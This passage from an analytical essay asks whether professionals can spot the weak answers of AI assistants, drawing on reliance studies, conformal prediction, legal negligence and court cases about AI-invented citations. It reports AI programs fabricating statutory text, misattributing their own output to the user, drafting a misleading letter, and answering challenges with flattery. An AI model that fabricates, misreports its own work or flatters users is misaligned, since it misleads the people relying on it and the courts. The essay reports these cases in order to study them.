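so the standard deviation is always √5, or about 2.2, times the average error. If the odd answer is 30% out, the average error is 6% and the standard deviation about 13%. If it is 10% out, they are 2% and 4.5%. The points fall almost on a straight line for any model and any league, because both measures are multiples of the same d. Most of the answers in the test were very accurate (79% of them to within 2%), so a handful of groups with one or two bad answers could fix the line.

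The arithmetic works only if most of the five answers are right, and the lawyer can't assume that. If all five are wrong by the same amount, d, the average error is d and the standard deviation is zero. The high R² therefore means that when the model made errors in this test, usually only one of the five answers was wrong. That is encouraging, but it applies only to these leagues and this question.

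The five groups farthest from the line all came from the two least covered leagues, the Finnish league and the Swedish hockey league. Four of the five were more stable than accurate. In some of them, the model didn't know or look up the number of games in the season and guessed about the same number each time. So stability was least reliable as a sign of accuracy where coverage was thinnest, which is where the lawyer needs such a sign.

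Filtering out such groups improves the fit without making any answer more accurate. The filter also works only if the model sometimes abstains. Gemini 3 Flash always gave a score, even for seasons after its training had ended, so the filter could not exclude anything for that model.

The engineer fitted a line to half the data, and it predicted average accuracy in the other half to within 3.6 percentage points. But both halves used the same eight leagues and the same question, so this does not test the method on a new subject, and the engineer presents the result only as a hypothesis.

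The filter may still be useful as a warning. Before relying on an answer about the island, the lawyer could switch search off and ask something easy to verify, such as the title of the island's main courts ordinance. If the assistant declines to answer, its training probably covers the island poorly, and five matching answers would prove little. The lawyer would learn less from a reply, because the assistant may be guessing.

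### A guarantee and its condition

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning any of these signals into a guarantee. Suppose the lawyer has 99 past questions about limitation periods with verified answers. For each question, software uses whatever measure is available to score how unlikely the model rated the correct answer. The software uses the 90th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new question, it lists every candidate period whose score is at or below the cut-off. The list will often contain a single period if the model rates one as much more likely than the rest, and several if the model is uncertain.

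The list will contain the right answer with a probability of at least 90%. If the new case is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the old scores, leaving ties aside. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right answer is on the list. In general, with n past cases and a permitted failure rate of α, the cut-off is the past score whose rank, counting from the lowest, is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

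The model can be badly calibrated and the score can be crude. A poor score makes the lists longer, but the guarantee still holds.

The proof requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. A question about the island does not meet that condition when the 99 old cases are all English. The model may assign the island's true period a lower probability than it gave any correct answer about England, and the list would then leave out the true period.

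Mixing a few island cases into the 99 does not solve the problem, because the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If 5% of questions concern the island, a system could omit the right answer from its list on all of those, include it on 94.7% of the rest, and still reach 90% overall. If island questions then grew to 20% of the practice's work, the list would include the right answer only 76% of the time.

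The lawyer could instead build a separate set of verified island cases. Under the formula, the set needs at least nine cases for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. An island with a few dozen lawyers may not have produced 99 suitable cases, and someone has to pay to verify each one. If the island's legislature then changes the period, the old cases no longer resemble the new ones, and the lawyer has to start collecting again.

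## What users can judge from the answer, past use and published information

Few practices have a stock of verified island cases, and the assistant's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers about the island are right. The lawyer therefore has to rely on ordinary judgement. Premise 3 is that the user has no other dependable way to tell which answers are weak. The lawyer could look for clues in the answer, recall how the assistant did on earlier questions, or read what its developer has published about the training data.

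### Reading the answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell from a model's answer alone whether it is right. Participants saw exam and trivia questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own probabilities, which the participants never saw, scored 0.75 to 0.78. Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

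A second experiment varied the wording and length of the replies. People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". They trusted longer explanations more, but those explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the replies whose wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, participants' judgements improved. The answers participants then chose on the exam questions were no better, probably because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

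Most participants were not experts, and the researchers picked questions on which the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A specialist reading about their own field should do better. But an English lawyer reading about the island's limitation law is in much the same position as the participants.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied which features of a reply affect whether people accept it. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with a prepared reply from an invented assistant that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the assistant.

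| What the reply contained | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which probably explains why participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers came without explanations or sources. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources were more useful because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

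Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the assistant was wrong, participants who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The participants who opened a source may have been more careful to begin with. Most of them still ended up with the wrong answer, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

Contradictions within a reply were another useful clue. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, and 83% of those whose explanations didn't. None of the explanations for right answers had a contradiction, so finding one is a good reason for doubt. But nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers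 had none either, and a reply that applied the English rule to the island throughout would also be consistent.

Questioning the assistant further seems to help little. Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then try again using follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why the answer might be wrong. Participants' final answers were unchanged in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants who questioned GPT-4's recommendations on a business case. GPT-4 kept its original conclusion and replied with more supporting figures, and later with apologies and flattery.

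GPT-4 is an old model. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns of the opposite fault, a tendency to agree with the user too readily. If the assistant has either fault, the lawyer learns little from how it responds to a challenge.

### Citations that seem to fit

Doctors who read the cited sources can do better than the lay participants did. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer and its sources from CORA, a retrieval system running on an open model. They judged whether the sources supported that answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed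 23 right ones to wrong.

Three physicians rated the sources for 192 of the questions. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians found support for its answer in the sources, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. These rates imply an AUROC of about 0.70, clearly better than the lay readers' 0.59 to 0.60, although the questions and models were different.

The same figures imply that CORA got 24 of the 192 questions wrong, and that 11 of those wrong answers had a source that most of the physicians thought supported them. If the physicians had accepted every answer that seemed supported, they would have accepted nearly half of the errors.

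Physicians were also more likely to give up a right answer when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. They kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no such support, but in only 8 of the 23 cases where they did. These numbers are small, and the physicians decided for themselves whether a source gave support, so those who found it may already have been less sure of their own answer.

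A page about the English Limitation Act could seem to support an answer about the island in this way, unless the lawyer also checks whether the Act applies there.

### What a run of good answers proves

Many people decide how much to trust an assistant by how well it has done so far. In the made-up practice, 95 of every 100 requests are well covered and have an error rate of 2%, while the other five are poorly covered and have an error rate of 40%. The assistant therefore makes on average 1.9 errors on the well-covered requests and 2.0 on the poorly covered ones, so about half of its errors come from 5% of the requests.

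The chance that any one request is both poorly covered and wrongly answered is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. The chance that a lawyer meets no such error in 50 requests is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so more than a third of lawyers would have no experience of the problem after 50 requests. About 14% would have seen no errors of any kind. A lawyer would need 149 requests to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one error on a poorly covered question.

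This assumes that the lawyer notices every error. If half of the errors on poorly covered questions go unnoticed, the share of lawyers who have noticed no such error after 50 requests rises from 36% to about 61%. A lawyer who notices one will probably also have seen an error on an ordinary question, since 50 requests produce about one of those on average. With one error of each kind, the errors appear to occur at random across the work.

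The record is much more informative when sorted by type of question. If the assistant has a 40% error rate on the island's law, the chance that it answers all six of six island questions correctly is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Checking its answers to six island questions would probably reveal the problem, whereas 50 ordinary requests include only two or three on poorly covered topics. But the lawyer has to think of testing the island's law separately, and would learn nothing from that test about unusual standstill clauses.

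Ibrahim and colleagues report that people struggle to judge from a model's successes and failures in one domain how it will do in another, and can give too much weight to memorable experiences. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong output or delegating work that people should have kept. People can over-rely on a model even if they don't trust machines in general, for instance when they are short of time.

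*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

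The study didn't test a real product, and a suggested category is simpler than a language model's written answer. Comparing right and wrong suggestions also doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the ten good suggestions at the start. Even so, this short record of success didn't enable these radiologists to recognise the failures that followed.

### Professionals given wrong advice

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes a spring 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. About half of the consultants worked on ideas for new products, a task that suited GPT-4. In that group, those who used GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality than those who didn't.

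The other half analysed a business problem from figures and interviews. The researchers chose this problem because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, and consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those who worked without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of GPT-4's abilities a "jagged technological frontier" because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

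Much better models have since replaced GPT-4, so the boundary must have moved. The experiment also doesn't measure how often consultants meet problems outside the boundary, since the researchers deliberately chose one that was. GPT-4 may also have failed because the analysis was hard, not because its training data covered it poorly. The result still matters for premise 3, because skilled people working in their own field did worse with the model than without it.

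Newer trials have planted errors in the advice that doctors receive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half of the physicians.

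Physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14.0 percentage points over all six cases. If the three unaltered recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three altered cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without the model, so it shows how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI advice than without any.

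People also have trouble telling afterwards whether the advice helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and got worse for 26. Both groups reported a stronger influence from the AI than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so feeling strongly influenced did not show that the AI had helped.

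Researchers set how often the advice is wrong in these trials, so the trials don't measure whether assistants do more harm than good overall. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials in which clinicians with a model did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, though the size of the gain varied and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

There is also some evidence that doctors in real clinics don't simply copy a model's suggestions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance. But doctors might agree with a sound assessment anyway, and the comparison doesn't show what they would do with a wrong one.

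A warning from outside the answer may help users judge it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light symbol showing a reliability rating averaged from three other models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

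This is good evidence against a strict reading of premise 3, because the physicians could use a warning when given one. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure, so either might account for the gain. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and other models have a fair chance of catching errors of that kind. If no model has learned the island's ordinance, all three raters may approve the English period, in which case the lawyer will see a green light.

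### What developers publish

Developers could spare users much of this guesswork by publishing what their models learned from, but few do so in any detail. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers' disclosures out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score was 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the 2025 edition had new questions and covered new companies. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

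The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, although they have until August 2027 to do so for models on the market before August 2025. In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks larger developers to describe their main datasets and name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each.

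That list may help a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer used its articles. It is much less useful to the lawyer. The website of a small island's legislature holds little text and will almost certainly be in the 90% that the list omits, so its absence would not show that the developer left it out of the training data.

The training cut-off date is more helpful, and developers often publish it. A lawyer who knows that Parliament changed the limitation period after that date knows not to rely on the model's memory for the current period, but the date doesn't help someone who hasn't heard about the change.

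Users can check more when a model's training data is public. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its Olmo models, and in 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that marks phrases in a model's reply that appear word for word in that data. The tool then shows the documents containing those phrases, usually within seconds. If every document it shows for the island answer concerns England, the lawyer has a specific reason to doubt the answer.

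If OLMoTrace finds no match, the model may still have learned the rule from text with different wording. A match doesn't prove the rule is correct, since even very frequent phrases can be hallucinations. The lawyer would still have to read the documents. OLMoTrace also works only where the training data are open, so a firm can't use it to trace answers from a leading commercial assistant.

### Do experts know when they are on unusual ground?

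Arguably, a competent lawyer needs none of this. The lawyer can see the island's name in the question and knows they have never practised there. Professionals learn to notice when a case is outside their experience, and that skill may be a better guide to where a model's training is thin than anything a developer publishes.

This is largely right for the island question. Any careful lawyer would treat a foreign jurisdiction as a reason to look further, and premise 3 is weak when the unusual feature is so obvious. Experience also helps in other fields. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often.

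The standstill agreement, by contrast, looks like routine work, and the lawyer may not notice the clause that makes it unusual. Even a lawyer who knows the field well can't tell which familiar tasks a model does badly. GPT-4 was far better at counting 30 letters than 29, which nobody would have guessed from their own experience of counting. Professionals can use their sense of what is unusual to predict where they might go wrong themselves, but the model may go wrong on different tasks.

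Sometimes a subject is both unfamiliar to the user and rare in the model's training text. For example, a disease that few doctors see is often one that few people have written about. A doctor may realise that such a case is strange but lack the experience to judge the model's answer.

People are also most likely to ask about what they don't know. Suppose the lawyer asks the assistant every poorly covered question but only a quarter of the well-covered ones, because they can answer the rest from memory. Of every 100 questions that arise in the practice, the assistant then receives about 24 well-covered and five poorly covered ones. Its error rate on these is 8.6%, compared with 3.9% if it received all 100. The review of medical education also reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, so this lawyer may be least critical of the answers most likely to be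 wrong.

Only measurement can show how far the errors of professionals and models overlap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) compares the problem to a 1986 software experiment, in which researchers ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Shared failures like these can be expected when some inputs are harder than others for every version. In breast screening, tumours that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

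Other evidence is more encouraging. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written medical cases in which physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than different models' errors did from one another. In the dermatology study, CORA's advice raised physicians' accuracy in every category of disease, which would have been very unlikely if CORA had failed wherever the physicians did.

Amoei and colleagues give a made-up example of what a hospital might find if it compared a clinician and a model on its own cases. Out of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 80, only the model is wrong on 60, and both are wrong on 15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about seven cases, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce. The model is wrong on about 16% of the cases the clinician gets wrong and 7% of those the clinician gets right. Yet it is still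 right on 80 of the clinician's 95 errors, which makes it a useful second opinion. Amoei and colleagues know of no published counts like these for a real hospital that uses a model, so we don't know whether the actual overlap is larger or smaller.

A professional who reveals their own view first can also make the model's answer less independent. Amoei and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which a model gave its diagnoses either before or after the clinician. In an analysis of 58 cases, the model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first. If the lawyer asks the assistant to confirm that the island allows six years, its agreement will be weaker evidence than the same answer to a question that didn't mention a number.

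## The professional's duty to check, and what checking catches

A lawyer who can't tell which of the assistant's answers are weak can check them all, as English courts already expect lawyers to do. Premise 4 is that checking does not fully make up for hidden gaps in coverage. Whether that premise is true depends largely on the kind of error an answer contains.

### Negligence and the standard of care

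A client who sues a lawyer for negligence has to prove that the lawyer owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused them a loss. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent lawyer, so inexperience and lack of time are not defences.

The courts leave the professions some room for judgement. In *Bolam*, a medical case from 1957, an English court held that a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. Forty years later, in *Bolitho*, the House of Lords added that the practice must stand up to logical scrutiny. Relying on unchecked output therefore would not become acceptable just because a whole profession did it.

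Suppose the assistant's answer gives the island's time limit for a negligence claim as six years when it is three, and a client's £100,000 claim lapses. The client could easily prove the duty and the loss, and the dispute would be about what a competent lawyer would have done with the answer.

Lawyers also owe duties to the court and to their regulator, and they can breach these even if nobody loses any money. The English cases below all concern such duties, not clients' claims for damages. Gatehouse Chambers' *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026), an article from a set of barristers, predicts that those claims will inevitably follow.

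### What courts and professional bodies require

In 2025 a homeless man challenged the London Borough of Haringey in the High Court, and his lawyers cited five cases that did not exist. According to Fenwick Elliott's *Ayinde, R (On The Application Of) V The London Borough Of Haringey* (2025), Mr Justice Ritchie called this improper and unreasonable. He couldn't be certain that the lawyers had used AI, but he thought using it without checking the references would also have been negligent. Prospect's *The use of artificial intelligence in courts* (2025) points out that the legal arguments were sound and that the lawyers could apparently have supported them with real cases.

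A more senior court then considered the case together with another one. In the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), Dame Victoria Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or address a court. These sources include the government's legislation database and the official law reports. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if they relied on a trainee's work. Courts can respond to a breach with public criticism, an order to pay costs, referral to a regulator or, in serious cases, proceedings for contempt.

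Dame Victoria applied solicitors' existing duties not to mislead the court and to provide a competent service. She made no exception for questions that a model usually answers correctly.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is more flexible. It advises that the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This works if the other contracts resemble the ones in the test. But a test on ordinary standstill agreements would show little about how well the tool summarises the one with the unusual clause, and the lawyer may not know the batch contains it.

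Surveyors have had a similar duty since March 2026, when a standard from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors took effect. A surveyor whose work depends materially on AI output must assess its reliability and record the assessment in writing. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American medical licensing bodies, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with AI and should be ready to explain why they followed a recommendation.

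All these bodies make the professional responsible for checking, but they offer no way to find out how well a model's training covers a request. A surveyor who records that an output is reliable may be judging by little more than how it looks and how the tool has performed before.

### How an invented rule got past three lawyers

In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Judge Mullen (2026) describes in unusual detail how checking can fail. The law firm involved, Pinsent Masons, disclosed 59 pages of a junior solicitor's exchanges with its AI program.

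An insolvency practitioner was changing firms, and Pinsent Masons asked the court for a routine order transferring his cases to someone else. The draft order would also have released him from liability. The judge could find no express power to release a liquidator in this way, so he asked Pinsent Masons where the power came from.

When the junior solicitor asked the AI program, it first cited rule 12.39 of the Insolvency Rules, which is actually about opening and inspecting court files. The junior then asked about rule 12.37, and the program replied that rule 12.37(5) expressly provided for release. Asked for the exact words, it produced a two-part rule that read like real legislation. The real rule 12.37(5) covers only who may apply when one of the outgoing office-holders is an administrator.

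The junior emailed the invented text to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once searched the Insolvency Act for such a power and found none, but she assumed the junior had found something she had missed and didn't look up the rule. The partner in charge assumed the quotation was genuine and replied that the documents were "good to go". The senior associate then gave the letter only a cursory review, because the partner had already seen it.

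Firms use several reviewers because each should catch some of what the others miss. If three people each catch 80% of errors independently, only 0.8% get past all three. But if the second and third don't check because they assume the first has, 20% get through, and if all three rely on one another this way, all the errors get through.

Judge Mullen noticed the problem because he knew that part of the rules and was surprised by a power he had never seen. He looked up the rule, then searched the Insolvency Rules for the quoted phrases and couldn't find them. A judge who knew the area less well might have accepted the letter. Judges fit these applications in around other work, and no opposing lawyer reads the papers. In *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar*, by contrast, the other side raised the suspicion that AI had produced incorrect citations, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

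When the court asked where the words came from, the AI program first attributed them to rule 12.37(8), which was also wrong. The junior then pasted in the full text of rule 12.37, and the program replied that the words appeared nowhere in it and recommended admitting this frankly. Instead, the junior had the program draft a letter explaining that the quotation had been a summary of several provisions. The senior associate approved the letter, and the firm sent it.

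Judge Mullen concluded that both letters were misleading, though he made no final findings of fact about the individual lawyers. He publicly admonished the firm and the two supervisors and decided against contempt proceedings. The firm had already referred itself to the solicitors' regulator.

### Bad lawyering, or tools that invite it?

One view is that such cases are just bad lawyering, and the transcripts in *Cork v Smith* strongly support it. The program's replies included repeated reminders to check the wording on the government's free legislation website, and a note that this would take only a few minutes. The junior sent the first letter nine minutes after the last of these reminders.

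In July 2026 Mr Justice Sweeting ruled on an extradition case in which the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, had cited two invented authorities. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that a junior barrister had carried them over into a second document, and that nobody had noticed them when the court considered permission to appeal. The CPS accepted that the citations had probably come from AI but blamed human failure to verify them. It then reviewed 78 other cases linked to the same lawyer and had no concerns about any of them, according to Rowe's *CPS caught citing 'non-existent' cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says*. That result is reassuring, but it also makes habitual carelessness a less likely explanation for the lawyer's mistake.

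A second CPS case came to light later in 2026, in a dispute over whether to prosecute a child. A senior prosecutor had cited in detail a Court of Appeal ruling that did not exist. UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*, summarising a Guardian report, traces the citation to an AI summary that probably appeared during an internet search, so the prosecutor may never have chosen to use an AI tool. She said she had meant a much older House of Lords decision, but two judges found that explanation unsatisfactory, as Head Topics' *CPS Prosecutor Cites Fictitious AI Case in High Court Rape Trial* also reports. The citation didn't affect the outcome. CPS policy already required people to review AI output.

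The opposing view is that the tools invite these mistakes. The invented rule in *Cork v Smith* had a plausible number and the style of the real Insolvency Rules. The program gave the rule's supposed text with a warning that the exact wording might be imprecise but the substance was as described. Someone who believed that warning would have expected to correct a few words, but the power described did not exist. As Judge Mullen quotes them, the replies that introduced the two false rules had no warning. A later reply attributed the quotation to the junior's own message, although the program had produced it.

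This fits premise 2, that the model does not reliably mark its weak answers. The program marked the quotation as doubtful but understated the doubt. We can't tell whether thin training coverage caused the invention, since nobody outside the supplier knows what the model learned about this rule.

The number of cases also suggests that carelessness by a few individuals is not the whole explanation. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on content invented by AI. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The software vendor Vaquill AI reports that it held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. That is about five new cases a day since December, up from about three a day over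 the previous six months.

More people are using AI, and judges now know what to look for, so the increase doesn't show that the tools or their users have become worse. Some of the people in the database had no lawyer. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because many lower courts don't publish their decisions. A separate British register, which counts disputed and likely errors as well as confirmed ones, had 101 entries after the second CPS case.

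Both views can be right. Each lawyer who skipped a simple check was at fault, and the courts had good reason to hold them responsible. But if people keep skipping the check, even in firms with detailed policies, a policy that depends on it provides weak protection. An article on Mondaq makes a similar point about sophisticated firms whose users ignore warnings to verify. Premise 4 depends on how often checking fails in practice, whoever is to blame.

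### Pleading ignorance, and failing to use AI

If the lawyer did not check the answer at all, they almost certainly could not excuse themselves by saying they had no way of knowing the training data barely covered the island. The duty in *Ayinde* applies to all research done with AI, whether or not the lawyer knows which answers are weak. In *Cork v Smith*, the senior associate gave evidence that she had not known about hallucinations, but Judge Mullen held that all three lawyers should have been aware of the dangers.

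Tumbridge, in *Can artificial intelligence be trusted for legal research?*, quotes an official warning to judges in England from December 2023 that a language model's view of the law often draws heavily on American law. If English law is underrepresented, a competent lawyer should expect the law of a small island to be even more so.

The lawyer has a better defence if they did check. Suppose they read the island's limitation ordinance and confirmed the period, but missed an unrelated ordinance that sets a shorter period for claims against public bodies. A court would probably judge the research much as it would have without AI, by asking whether a competent lawyer would have found the second ordinance. If a reasonable search could have missed it, the lawyer may not have been negligent. This is an inference from general principles, because the cases so far have mostly involved errors that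 a few minutes' checking would have exposed.

Lawyers can often reasonably rely on a standard textbook without tracing every statement to its source, and a research tool might one day deserve similar trust. Dame Victoria criticised "freely available" tools, which leaves some room for a specialist product with good test results for the jurisdiction in question. But good average results across many jurisdictions would not justify relying on it for the island.

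Professionals could also become liable for not using AI. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. A radio would have brought them a weather warning, but few tug owners supplied radios then. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The American Bar Association acknowledges in its opinion that lawyers may eventually have to use generative AI to do some tasks competently. In medicine, a patient with a missed skin disease could cite CORA, the retrieval system that made physicians in dermatology more accurate.

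Any duty to use AI would have to be specific to the task. GPT-4 helped consultants with one task and made them less accurate on another, so evidence that a tool helps with common skin diseases would not oblige a doctor to use it for rare ones. A general duty would push professionals to rely on AI even where it is weakest. A professional could be at fault for using a tool on one request and for not using it on the next, with no clear sign of how the two requests differ.

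### Errors that are cheap to find and errors that aren't

Whether a check works depends on what is wrong with the answer. The table gives rough estimates of the effort involved.

| Error | How the lawyer could find it | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case or rule | Look up the reference | Minutes |
| Misquoted text | Compare it with the source | Minutes |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Read the source | Minutes to hours |
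| Wrong legal test | Know or research the right one | Hours |
| Omitted exception | Repeat the research | Hours or days |
| Caveat lost from a long document | Compare it closely with the original | Hours |

Tumbridge describes a Canadian case, *Hussein v. Canada*, that involved several of these errors. A lawyer relied on a tool designed for Canadian immigration work. Its output cited two invented cases, gave the wrong test for when a court may consider new evidence, and supported that test with a real case on a different subject. The judge pointed out that the real case had only 29 paragraphs and would take a few minutes to review. Reading it would have shown the lawyer that it was irrelevant, but not what the right test was.

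An omitted exception is even harder to catch, because nothing in the answer is false. If the island has a shorter limitation period for some claims, an answer that leaves it out can cite a real ordinance and quote it correctly. The lawyer can verify every sentence and still miss the deadline. To find the omission, they have to search for exceptions without knowing whether any exist.

Formal requirements to check mostly target errors that are easier to catch. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule in one American state that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A filing based on an answer that left out an exception could still comply fully. The court databases have the same bias because they record only the errors someone caught, which Charlotin notes are typically fake citations. Two thousand recorded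 cases are therefore very weak evidence of how often AI research omits something important.

Premise 4 is weak for invented citations, since a lawyer who looks up every reference will catch nearly all of them with little effort. It is much stronger for omissions, which even a careful check can miss.

Omissions also arise when a model edits a document. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft tested how well 19 models preserve a document's contents through a series of edits. They used real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music.

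Each model received pairs of instructions in which the second reversed the first. For example, a model had to split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Each instruction started a new session, so the model had only the current files to work from. After ten pairs, or 20 edits, software compared the result with the original and weighted changes by their importance in each field. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 would lower a recipe's score sharply, while reordering the ingredients would not lower it at all.

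The table shows average scores for the three best models and one older model, where 100 means that the document survived intact.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost about 25% on average, and Laban and colleagues conclude that current models are "unreliable delegates". A user who looked only at the first two edits would have had a much better impression of them.

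The results differed greatly between fields. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved at least 98% of the document, the researchers' standard for being ready to work unsupervised. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met this standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models tended to do worse on ordinary prose and in niche fields. We would expect this if training coverage matters, but Python's strict structure may also make it easier to edit without loss.

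When Laban and colleagues let four models run code and edit files, the models' scores fell by a further 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4's fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The researchers describe their set-up as basic, and coding agents with more freedom have done very well in rare programming languages, so this test doesn't rule out tools as a solution.

The 25% figure also doesn't predict what will happen to a typical contract. Few lawyers would order 20 major reorganisations in a row without looking at the document, and stronger models have since come out. The pattern of errors carries over better. The models made a few serious mistakes in otherwise sound text, and these are hard for a reviewer to catch. If a model has altered one clause out of 200 and the lawyer reads 20 at random, the chance of finding the error is 10%.

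Software that marks every change would easily catch this error if the model was supposed to edit only one clause. It is less useful after a reorganisation, when nearly every line has moved. Asking a second model to compare the two versions may not be enough either. Laban and colleagues tried several general-purpose similarity measures, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, and none accounted for more than 25% of the variation in the researchers' own detailed scores.

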